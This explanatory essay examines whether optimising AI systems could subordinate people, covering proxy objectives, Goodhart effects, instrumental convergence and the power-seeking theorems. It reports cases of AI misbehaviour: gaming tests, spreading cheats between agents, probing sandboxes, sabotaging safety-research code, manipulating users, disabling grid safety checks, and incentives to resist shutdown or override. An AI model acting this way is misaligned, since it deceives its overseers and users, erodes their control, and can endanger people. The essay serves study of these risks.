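# Could optimising AI systems subordinate people? The optimisation-as-domination argument and its critics

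## What the argument says and where it comes from

"Optimisation-as-domination" is a descriptive label for an argument about advanced AI that no single author has set out in full. If a system pursues a goal by the most efficient route, that route may include deceiving, coercing or controlling people, and a capable enough system could do this to whole populations. The argument doesn't require the system to hate anyone or to feel anything. Its parts come from work on badly specified objectives, on power as a means to most goals, and on systems that change what people want.

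### Objectives, rewards and policies

Optimisation means searching among possible actions or designs for the one that scores highest on a given measure, called the objective. For example, people want a home heating system to keep them comfortable without costing too much. Software cannot measure comfort directly, so the manufacturer relies on a hallway thermometer and the gas meter. "Keep the hallway at 20 degrees on as little gas as possible" is a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what people want that can differ from it.

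Engineers train the software by running it through thousands of simulated winters. After each simulated hour they give it a reward, a number that is high if the hallway was near 20 degrees and the boiler burned little gas. Training makes the behaviour that earned high rewards more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that sets how far each radiator valve opens for any combination of hour, weather and temperature.

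Suppose the policy scores very well by heating the hallway and leaving the bedrooms cold. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated measure in a way the designers did not intend. It can happen even if the software has no representation of bedrooms and no goal. A system is goal-directed if it chooses actions because it expects them to bring about some outcome, which a table of valve settings does not do. Training on a reward might produce a system that pursues the reward, something close to it, or nothing in particular.

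### Harm, coercion, domination and disempowerment

Writers on AI risk often confuse these four with one another. Tenants who fall ill in cold bedrooms have suffered harm, though nobody has forced them to do anything. If a cleverer controller cut off the hot water until the tenants agreed to keep the hallway door shut, that would be coercion, which means making people act against their will by force or threat.

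Domination is harder to spot because it can exist without anyone interfering. In republican political philosophy, where the idea comes from, it means holding a power to interfere in people's lives that those people do not control, whether or not anyone uses it. Tenants are dominated if the controller could shut off their heat at any time and they could not overrule it, even if every room stays warm all winter. Disempowerment is people's loss of influence over what happens to them and their societies. A town loses influence if it hands its heating to software, then its power grid, then its budget, until nobody there can run or replace any of it, even if everyone agreed at each stage.

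These can occur separately in the scenarios too. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, warned of a "false utopia", a world that people today might judge desirable but that has irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing. Such a world could come about without any threats. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith puts the stages in separate premises, so a reader can accept one without accepting the next. His well-known version of the case for AI risk is reproduced in Thorstad (2026), *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Carlsmith's premises include the claims that some AI systems will seek power over humans, that this will grow into the full disempowerment of humanity, and that such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, meaning one that ruins humanity's long-term prospects.

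### The five steps

Put together from its sources, the argument runs as follows.

1. The objective leaves out something people value. This is false if designers can state everything that matters, or if the system can work out the rest and treats it as part of the objective.
2. Control over people would help to reach the objective. This is false if leaving people free, or trading with them, always serves the objective at least as well.
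3. Nothing else the system values holds it back. This is false if the system gives people's freedom, or a rule against overriding them, enough weight to outweigh the gain from control.
4. Training does produce such systems. This is false if real training methods yield systems with no lasting goals, or with many goals that keep one another in check.
5. They are able to succeed at scale. This is false if people, institutions or other machines can stop them before their control spreads.

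The conclusion requires all five steps. Someone who gave each step an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the conclusion about a 33 per cent chance. At 50 per cent a step, that falls to about 3 per cent. So people who disagree only mildly about each step can disagree widely about the conclusion. An incomplete objective can also do harm even if the other four steps fail, so rejecting the conclusion still leaves plenty to worry about.

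Proponents divide the argument into different premises. Carlsmith has six, beginning with two that the list above omits: that powerful goal-directed systems will become feasible by 2070, and that there will be strong incentives to build them. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects human extinction if superintelligence is built with anything like current methods. *The Problem* has three premises: superintelligent AI is very likely to be goal-oriented, it is very likely to pursue the wrong goals, and building it with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous. "The wrong goals" covers an omission in the objective, the absence of any competing value, and a prediction about training, and a critic may accept one of these and reject another.

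### Russell's cancer cure

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave an example in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Thorstad quotes the passage. People ask a future superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, because someone dies of cancer every 3.5 seconds. Within hours the system has read the entire biomedical literature and come up with millions of untested compounds. A few weeks later it has given everyone alive several kinds of tumour, because testing the compounds on the whole population is the fastest way to find a cure.

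One cancer death every 3.5 seconds is about 25,000 a day, or nine million a year, so there is good reason to hurry. But the request specifies time to a cure, and saving lives is only the motive for it. If the tumours killed one in a hundred of the world's eight billion people before the cure arrived, 80 million would die, roughly nine years' worth of cancer deaths at the current rate. A system that counted deaths would therefore reject the plan if ordinary research could find a cure within about nine years, and accept it otherwise. Counting deaths is a better proxy than time to a cure and changes the answer in some cases, but neither measure includes consent, which makes the example a strong illustration of step 1.

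Russell assumes the remaining steps. Control over people helps the system (step 2) because he picked a task, cancer research, that needs human bodies. Nothing holds the system back (step 3) because he gives it no other values. He supposes that a machine that has mastered biomedicine still treats one sentence as a complete statement of what people want, but he doesn't describe any training that would produce such a machine (step 4). He also assumes that it reaches every person on Earth within weeks and that nobody stops it (step 5).

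Thorstad disputes the assumption that an AI system would take its instructions literally. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best available, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it refused, on the ground that the goal was to save lives and not to cause unnecessary harm. Thorstad argues that wildly wrong objectives are easy to imagine if engineers must hard-code goals as simple instructions, but that nobody should assume future systems will take instructions that way.

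The exchange is good evidence that a model can understand what a request leaves out. It is weaker evidence of how a model would act, because Thorstad only asked a hypothetical question. The model had no trial to speed up and no reward for doing so. The faulty instruction was also in the prompt, whereas the model's refusal came from its training, which used other objectives. The exchange therefore shows that a bad prompt need not lead to a bad plan, but it doesn't show what a bad reward would do.

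Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning computer scientist, accepts that a very smart AI would understand what people meant by a request, but he still worries. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports an interview in which Hinton imagined an AI given the task of reducing carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent system would conclude that it should get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. But Hinton said that present systems are mainly concerned with achieving whatever goal people give them, rather than with human well-being. He added that an AI much smarter than people would often take control from them simply because "that's the way to get stuff done". This could happen even if the AI understood the request correctly, because people could be slow and get in its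 way.

### From Wiener to Walsh

The worry about objectives is older than most of the field. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), began with draughts programs that could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He argued that such machines find strategies their makers did not foresee, faster than their makers can follow. If people cannot step in once a machine has started, he wrote, they need to be certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they actually want. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learns to fight from war games and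 wins on points while sacrificing the nation's survival.

Neither machine gains anything by controlling people, and Wiener never explained why a bottle factory would come to rule its owner. His article discusses domination separately, using the example of slavery. He observed that masters want slaves to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He thought clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman owners.

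In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom added a step to the argument and rejected the comparison with slaves. Humans are rarely willing slaves, he wrote, but a superintelligence (an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field) could have serving humanity as its top goal, with no wish to revolt. It could equally have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Such a system would resist any attempt to change that goal, and would turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. On this account, a superintelligence could kill people, block them or persuade them to behave differently because they might interfere with its goal, not because intelligence breeds rebellion. Bostrom also anticipated Thorstad's reply by two decades: people could ask a superintelligence to help work out what they really meant. He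 thought its designers should still be careful about the goal they give it at the start.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that even a machine with an innocent goal would resist interference. He made the argument in a conference paper, *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008), and in a talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). His example was a chess robot. It will resist being switched off, because it could then play no more chess. It will also try to get more space, time, energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal, and it has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts. This is step 2 in general form, and it means the argument doesn't depend on tasks like cancer research, where the use of human bodies is obvious.

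Omohundro assumed a rational agent that maximises expected utility, meaning the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. To justify this assumption, he argued that someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy, and that others can exploit the inconsistency for money. A self-improving AI would therefore have an incentive to remove such flaws from itself. But consistency does not limit what an agent values. A perfectly consistent chess robot could attach enormous value to leaving people alone, so the argument does not support step 3. Bostrom later weakened the argument further by pointing out that agents who do not expect to meet a clever exploiter lose little by being somewhat inconsistent.

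That remark comes from *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012), which gave the two main ideas their usual names. The orthogonality thesis is that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on which final goal it can have. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as survival and resources. Bostrom's example is a system whose only goal is to calculate decimals of pi. It may cooperate with people as long as cooperation yields more digits, and destroy them once it expects that to yield more. Giving a system a modest goal may not prevent this, because an agent with the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources forever to keep checking that it had made 32.

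Bostrom presented orthogonality as a claim about which minds are possible. He said much less about which minds engineers are likely to build, mainly that a machine with a simple goal, such as calculating pi, would probably be easier to make than one with human values. That judgement looks weaker now than it did in 2012, because language models learn from vast amounts of human writing. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom went further than in the paper and argued that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating machine superintelligence. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow quotes that claim in *Instrumental Convergence?* and uses decision theory to test the reasoning behind it.

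In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) turned the old worry into a criticism of the whole field's approach. He describes a "standard model" in which engineers design systems to optimise a fixed, known objective. He expects this model to become untenable in real-world use, because people cannot specify objectives completely and correctly. He proposes machines that remain uncertain about the true objective, which directly addresses step 1 of the argument.

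The most recent popular version is by Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales. *AI's 'King Midas' problem* (Walsh and Osborne, 2026), an excerpt from Walsh's book *God AI* that Live Science published on 5 December 2026, takes its name from the legendary king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. Here the careless wish is a poorly thought-out prompt to an advanced AI. Walsh therefore places the fault with the user, whereas Wiener placed it with whoever programmed the machine. This makes the danger easier to picture, but it also leaves the example open to Thorstad's reply, since a prompt is only a request to a system whose training is already over.

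Walsh does not accept the argument as it stands. In September 2026, in the Australian Human Rights Institute's *How would AI actually kill all humans?*, he called the paperclip story a case of "perfect execution of improperly specified objectives" but objected that it confuses intelligence with power. He argued that turning the planet into paperclip factories would take planning permission, that interest groups would go to court, and that activists would stand in front of the bulldozers. This is a fair objection to step 5 if the machine acts alone and in the open. It has less force against a system that works by persuasion, a possibility Bostrom had already raised in 2003. A comparison in Walsh's own book also weakens his objection. According to a review in The Point (2026), he describes corporations as superintelligent entities that humans have already created and that are more powerful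 than any individual, since Apple can make an iPhone but nobody can make one from scratch. Corporations get planning permission through the people who work for them.

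## How an incomplete objective pushes a system to sacrifice what it leaves out

Russell's cancer cure goes wrong because its objective leaves out one thing, consent. Turning that story into an argument requires showing under what conditions an omission from an objective must end badly, whatever is left out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about this, which is still the clearest formal support for step 1.

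### The incomplete-proxy theorem

In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but a robot's proxy objective includes only some of them. Each attribute has a lowest possible value, and resources are limited, so once everything is in use the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The robot keeps the same proxy forever, improves its score step by step, and eventually gets as close as possible to the highest score.

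If this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes, and score higher, so the process would not have settled. The robot needs no hostility toward the omitted attribute to do this, since leaving resources there does nothing for its score.

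A minimum might be tolerable, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell needed a further theorem to show harm. It assumes that any change to the world, taken far enough, becomes impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Under those conditions the person ends up worse off than at the start, and if the attribute can fall without limit, so can the person's utility. The Alignment Newsletter, a research digest edited by Rohin Shah of DeepMind, put the conditions for such harsh trade-offs more plainly. Returns on each attribute must diminish towards zero, the value of one attribute and the resources it requires must not depend on the level of the others, and every extra unit must use at least some fixed amount of resources.

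Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. It affects advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of what they see and the well-being of the community, and total value is the sum of the four. Because attention is finite, they cap the sum of the squares of the four numbers at 100. Total value is highest, at 20, when each number is 5. A system that counts only revenue and engagement quality would push both to about 7.1, and even if the other two fell no lower than zero, the total would be about 14. They tried every pair of attributes as the proxy objective, and each time total value eventually dropped below its starting level.

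### A planner with 100 hours

A smaller example shows when the damage happens. Suppose a planner divides the 100 waking hours in someone's week between measured output *m* and personal freedom *f*. The true value is ln *m* + ln *f*, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra hour given to either one adds less value than the hour before. The proxy is ln *m* alone, which leaves out freedom.

| Output, *m* | Freedom, *f* | Proxy, ln *m* | True value, ln *m* + ln *f* |
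|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 3.91 | 7.82 |
| 90 | 10 | 4.50 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | 4.60 | 2.30 |

True value is highest at 50 hours of output and 50 hours of freedom. Moving from 50 to 90 hours of output raises the proxy by 0.59 and lowers true value by 1.02. Moving from 99 to 99.9 raises the proxy by less than 0.01, lowers true value by 2.29, and leaves the person six free minutes a week. The last small gains in the proxy reduce true value the most because, with *m* hours of output and *f* hours of freedom, an extra hour of output adds about 1/*m* to the proxy while the lost hour of freedom subtracts about 1/*f* from true value. At 90 hours of output the loss is nine times the gain, and at 99.9 it is 999 times.

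If the planner starts at 10 hours of output, the proxy and the true value rise together until output reaches 50 hours, so anyone checking during that stretch would see nothing wrong. By the 50-hour point, the planner has collected 70 per cent of all the proxy gain it can ever get.

The disaster also depends on the proxy leaving freedom out entirely. If the proxy gives freedom half its proper weight, the planner stops at 67 hours of output, and true value is 7.71, barely below the best possible. At a tenth of the proper weight, it stops at 91 hours, and true value is 6.72. So a proxy can be quite badly wrong about how much freedom matters and still do far less harm than one that ignores it. Carlsmith makes a related criticism of the popular idea that extreme optimisation for a slightly wrong goal leads somewhere worthless. He thinks the argument isn't airtight, because someone still has to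 explain when and why pursuing the slightly wrong goal and pursuing the true one lead to different outcomes. He adds that, taken at face value, the idea would imply that extreme optimisation for most people's values would be worthless by other people's, since human values differ slightly too.

### Which conditions are strong

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is about a robot that keeps one proxy forever because people cannot or do not correct it, whereas companies revise their training objectives all the time. The two researchers also prove that regularly revising the objective, or holding the omitted attributes constant, can restore the gains under some conditions.

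How far the omitted attribute can fall matters just as much. If a law guaranteed everyone 20 free hours a week, the planner would stop at 80 hours of output, and true value would be 7.38. The disaster also results partly from the choice of a logarithm, which makes zero freedom infinitely bad. If true value were the sum of the square roots of *m* and *f*, taking every free hour would cut it from 14.1 to 10, a serious but limited loss.

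An argument about people depends most on the condition that lowering an omitted attribute always frees resources for the proxy. This condition often fails, because rested people who can make their own decisions tend to work better. If output were proportional to *m* times *f*, for example, a planner that maximised only output would choose 50 hours of each, exactly what the person wants, even though it gave freedom no value of its own. But this protects people only as long as output depends on them.

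Finally, the theorem assumes a system that optimises its objective as far as it can. Shah called the paper a nice formalisation of several important points, but wrote in the same newsletter that he doesn't much like the picture of AI risk as utility maximisers pursuing the wrong reward. In the comments, he called expected-utility maximisation a poor model of what AI systems will be like by default. He thought this was probably a minority view.

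### Goodhart's law and the overoptimisation curves

The planner is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The mildest of several ways this can happen is through random noise. If a proxy equals true quality plus random error, picking the highest scorer partly means picking the luckiest. When the error varies as much as true quality does, about half of any measured gain is real. True quality still improves, so noise of this simple kind never makes further optimisation harmful.

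To sacrifice what the objective leaves out, the search has to reach unusual cases in which the proxy no longer tracks quality. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example. In response to a prompt, a model produces a good answer (true quality 0.9) 49 per cent of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49 per cent of the time, and a bad one (0.4) 2 per cent of the time. The proxy, which mixes true quality with a spurious feature, scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 respectively. It looks useful because it ranks the two common answers correctly, but it gives the rare bad answer the highest score.

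If the model writes several answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, average true quality first rises and then falls. It is 0.74 with a single answer, 0.84 with the best of four, 0.73 with the best of 20 and 0.47 with the best of 100. Four answers are very likely to include a good one and seldom include the bad one. The proxy stays the same, but a larger set of answers is more likely to include the bad one, which the proxy scores too highly.

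Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern in real language models. Developers often train such models with a reward model, a separate model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Human ratings were too expensive for the experiment, so the OpenAI researchers replaced them with judgements from a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. It judged 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those judgements, then optimised a language model against each proxy.

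The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the original's. When Gao and his colleagues picked the best of *n* answers, the gold score followed *d*(α − β*d*). With reinforcement learning, which trains the model on its rewards, it followed *d*(α − β log *d*). Here α sets how quickly real gains arrive and β how quickly the proxy's errors cancel them. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the model is no better than when it started. They fitted this curve on samples of up to 1,000 answers and then correctly predicted the result for 60,000.

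Bigger reward models and more data gave better results, but a bigger language model did not exploit the proxy more. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for a model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This is evidence against the claim that a more capable system always does more damage with the same faulty proxy, at least for models of that size. The "true" score was also only a bigger model's estimate. Still, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar decline in training methods that use no separate reward model, and the reinforcement-learning curve fits them too.

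### Rare, enormous errors

Developers usually penalise a language model during training for moving too far from the original. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) conclude in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether this penalty is enough to prevent the decline depends on how often the proxy makes enormous errors.

Statisticians call a distribution of errors heavy-tailed when errors become rarer only slowly as they get larger. A model can then behave normally almost all the time and occasionally produce an answer that the proxy greatly overrates. One answer in 100,000 with an error of a million adds 10 to the average reward, and the penalty is tiny because the model has hardly changed. Kwa and his colleagues proved that, with heavy-tailed errors, average reward can rise without limit while true value stays the same. If errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true value, relaxing the penalty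 instead raises true value without limit.

"Catastrophic" is a strong word for this, since it means only that the training achieved nothing. Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models for heavy tails, using tens of thousands of random and machine-written texts and a deliberate search for texts the models overrate. The results looked light-tailed. They add that capping the reward prevents the problem altogether. But they doubt that real errors are unrelated to true value. The curves that Gao and colleagues measured support that doubt, because they show a decline that light-tailed, unrelated errors should not have produced.

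*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes more cases by comparing the tail of the error with the tail of true value. If true value has the heavier tail, optimisation stays useful. As the error's tail grows heavier, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. The theory therefore predicts collapse only for some kinds of error.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) is the most direct recent retest. The MIT researchers used a much larger gold model, with 70 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the logarithm of the number of comparisons or the distance the model may move, whichever is smaller. This formula fitted their results very closely. It implies that going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain the data can support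 by only about 41 per cent, so more human feedback helps, but it takes a great deal of it to make room for more optimisation.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes training a model on legal reasoning with a proxy that rewarded surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed around zero. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this as the usual pattern in large models, which seldom collapse and more often learn to look good under evaluation without doing what the developers wanted.

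*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) revived the stronger claim with a new theorem about fixed objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. The theorem concerns how much information about people's wishes an objective must contain to be safe when an extremely capable system pursues it, rather than how many attributes the objective omits. The minimum grows as safe outcomes become rarer. It also grows as any particular outcome becomes harder to reach, because a system that cannot reach one safe outcome needs information about others. Catastrophe in this setting results from the system's competence, since random behaviour would be useless but safe.

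How alarming this is depends on the numbers assumed. Suppose that value runs from 0 to 1, that anything below 0.5 is a catastrophe, that pursuing a random goal yields about 0.01, and that any given outcome is within reach one time in a billion. The formula then requires about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes. Developers train language models on much more text than that, though only some of it is about what people want. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure by supposing that specifying one outcome could take terabytes and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Their main theorem also assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about similar outcomes. They acknowledge this limitation and argue that allowing some generalisation doesn't help much, but they allow only a very restricted kind, and language models seem to generalise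 far better.

### Shortcuts in trained models

Recent AI systems take unintended shortcuts, and most of the evidence comes from programming, where automatic tests supply the reward. A test suite is a proxy for working software. *SpecBench* (2026) measures the gap between the two by letting an AI agent see one set of tests and grading it on another. An agent that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones has satisfied the proxy without producing working software. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), models exploited flaws in their tasks at rates ranging from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. These models faced the same kind of imperfect checks, so a faulty proxy does not by itself determine how often a system exploits it.

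The difficulty of a task also matters. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave recent models 20 hard tasks from large open-source projects such as Linux, and ran each model three times on each task. Gui had blocked the network and removed later versions of the code, so there was no answer to find. Nearly every model still looked for one, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. The models searched the project's history for a future fix, then its raw storage, and then the rest of the machine, where some probed the limits of the isolated environment they ran in. Gui attributes this to training environments that accidentally contained the answers and so rewarded models for looking. If that is right, the searching is a learned habit and need not involve a plan to gain access to anything.

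A model that learns to cheat can also start to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it in coding environments from Anthropic's production training where those cheats worked. One cheat made the program quit early and signal success. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also misbehaved in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour went away, which suggests that the misbehaviour depended more on what the model took cheating to mean than on the cheating itself.

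Cheating can also spread from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, so an honest agent had to submit code that failed or report the fault. Among agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7 per cent cheated when working alone, compared with 33 per cent in the first round of working in teams, before they could see any teammate's work. Vaid found that the gap was due to a single line in the teams' instructions, which said that work would be accepted if it passed the tests the agents could see.

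When the team's shared record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those who had started with an empty record. This effect mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

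Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and put one persistent cheater in each. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in any experiment, and in all 84 cases where it saw that a cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test.

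These results don't fit well with the picture of a relentless optimiser. An agent that optimised only for passing the test should cheat whether or not anyone approves. But Vaid's agents copied the same cheat far more often when the record marked it as accepted, and two warnings from honest agents cut the number of cheaters from 61 out of 80 to 2. That looks more like following the local norm than maximising a score. Agents also copied the cheat partly because a teammate's example showed them how to do it. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems, so the results provide little evidence of how often cheating would start to spread this way in ordinary use.

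The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a Google DeepMind project in which agents wrote mathematical proofs for a computer to check. One agent discovered that it could make a theorem trivially true by redefining its symbols, without changing the text. The platform automatically saved accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones while looking for good technique. Soon the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

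The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* urges caution about how strongly such behaviour spreads. In one incident, OpenAI agents probably found the message board where others had posted exploits only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments avoid that problem because he controlled what each agent saw.

### From cheating a test to controlling a person

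Almost all of these shortcuts exploit a test, a grader or a file. They are good evidence that training can produce systems that satisfy a proxy at the expense of its purpose, but much weaker evidence that such systems will try to control people, because the environments usually contained nobody the systems would have benefited from controlling.

A model trained to win people's approval can learn to deceive them, much as it might learn to cheat on a test. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared a model trained on an imperfect reward for human approval with one trained on whether its answers were correct. The approval-trained model learned to persuade evaluators even when it was wrong, and the other did so much less. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated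 users. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

Deceiving someone to get a good rating falls far short of controlling their life. A system would go that far only if people could still affect its score after the rating, for instance by discovering the deception and correcting the score. The system would also have to optimise its score beyond a single task and have some way to act on those people. Finally, controlling them would have to be easier than the alternatives, and often it isn't, because an agent that can rewrite the tests doesn't need to threaten the tester. Easy shortcuts may even make domination less likely, because they let the system get a high score with little effort.

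The 12 per cent sabotage rate in the Anthropic study comes closest to linking an incomplete objective with the subordination of people. Some of that sabotage would have made it harder for researchers to detect cheating, so the model had gone from cheating on a test to weakening people's ability to check on it. But the sabotage didn't require anyone to lose any freedom, and the researchers had deliberately taught the model how to cheat.

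A faulty objective could also lead a system to control people by directly rewarding control. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a proxy that gives a small reward for reaching something useful only as a means. In its main example, reaching the real goal brings a large reward but is followed by a long stretch with little reward, while staying at the means brings a small reward continuously. A system that maximises its average proxy reward therefore never moves on to the goal. Similarly, if evaluators gave even slightly higher marks to an assistant for getting people to follow its suggestions, the assistant could come to seek influence over people as an end in itself.

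People can also suffer badly without anyone trying to control them. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that manages software for an electricity grid and is scored on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so the tests still pass. A catastrophic blackout becomes much more likely, although the agent has coerced nobody. The engineers would become an obstacle only if they noticed and tried to restore the thresholds.

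Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, bases his case on that last possibility. Like Omohundro and Bostrom, he argues that a capable system with a settled goal has a reason to weaken people's power to override it. He says it might do so without hurting anyone, by influencing people or making itself indispensable. Clark accepts that his argument identifies an incentive and doesn't predict what systems will do, and that nobody yet knows whether today's frontier models represent being shut down as undesirable.

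## Why power and open options help with most goals

Clark's argument is one case of the instrumental convergence thesis. Step 2, that control over people would help to reach the objective, also depends on this thesis. In a 2012 paper, Bostrom calls something convergent if having it would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for many different goals and in many circumstances. He concludes that many intelligent agents will probably pursue such things.

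Clark lists Bostrom's five examples: survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology, and resources. Keeping present goals is on the list because an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible will get fewer of them if someone rewrites its goal. Neither Bostrom nor Omohundro used the word "power" much, but the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that most if not all of these examples are forms of it. An agent has to exist to bring anything about, and more money or knowledge lets it bring about more.

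Bostrom's definition combines the claim that something would help an agent with the claim that the agent will pursue it. Thorstad separates the two, since money would help him in many ways but he would not rob a bank to get it. Most of the mathematical work assumes that an agent does whatever best serves its goal, and under that assumption the second claim follows from the first.

### Power as average achievable value

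In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) developed the first formal theory of what most goals have in common. The paper appeared online that year and at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021. The theory uses a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice in which the world is always in one of a finite number of states. At each step the agent picks an action, and the current state and the action together determine the probability of each possible next state.

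A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent receives that number as its reward when it is in that state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90 per cent of its value and a reward two steps away for 81 per cent. A policy is optimal if no other policy yields more total discounted reward.

Turner and his colleagues define the power of a state *s* as

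Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over *R* of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

where *R* is a reward function and *V*\*(*s*) is the most discounted reward that an agent with that reward function can collect starting from *s*. They subtract *R*(*s*), the reward for *s* itself, because the agent is already there and can do nothing about it. The fraction in front turns a total over all future steps into an amount per step, since otherwise a very patient agent would have infinite power everywhere. So the power of a state is how well an agent starting there could do, on average, if someone handed it a goal at random.

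For example, suppose a robot at a research station can either switch itself off or walk into a corridor. The corridor leads to a laboratory, a greenhouse and a workshop, and the robot will stay for good in whichever it enters. Each state has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. A robot that is off collects the same reward for ever, and that reward averages 1/2, so its power is 1/2. A robot in the corridor can pick the best of three rewards, which averages 3/4. With *n* rooms the average is *n*/(*n* + 1), so each extra room adds less than the one before. The second adds about 0.17, and a fourth would add only 0.05.

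### What "most reward functions" means

The formula depends on how likely each reward function is, and nobody knows that for future systems. Turner and colleagues avoid needing these probabilities by counting permutations. They take a reward function and reassign its rewards among the states in every possible way. A claim holds for "most" reward functions if, for every starting function, at least as many of these rearrangements support the claim as contradict it.

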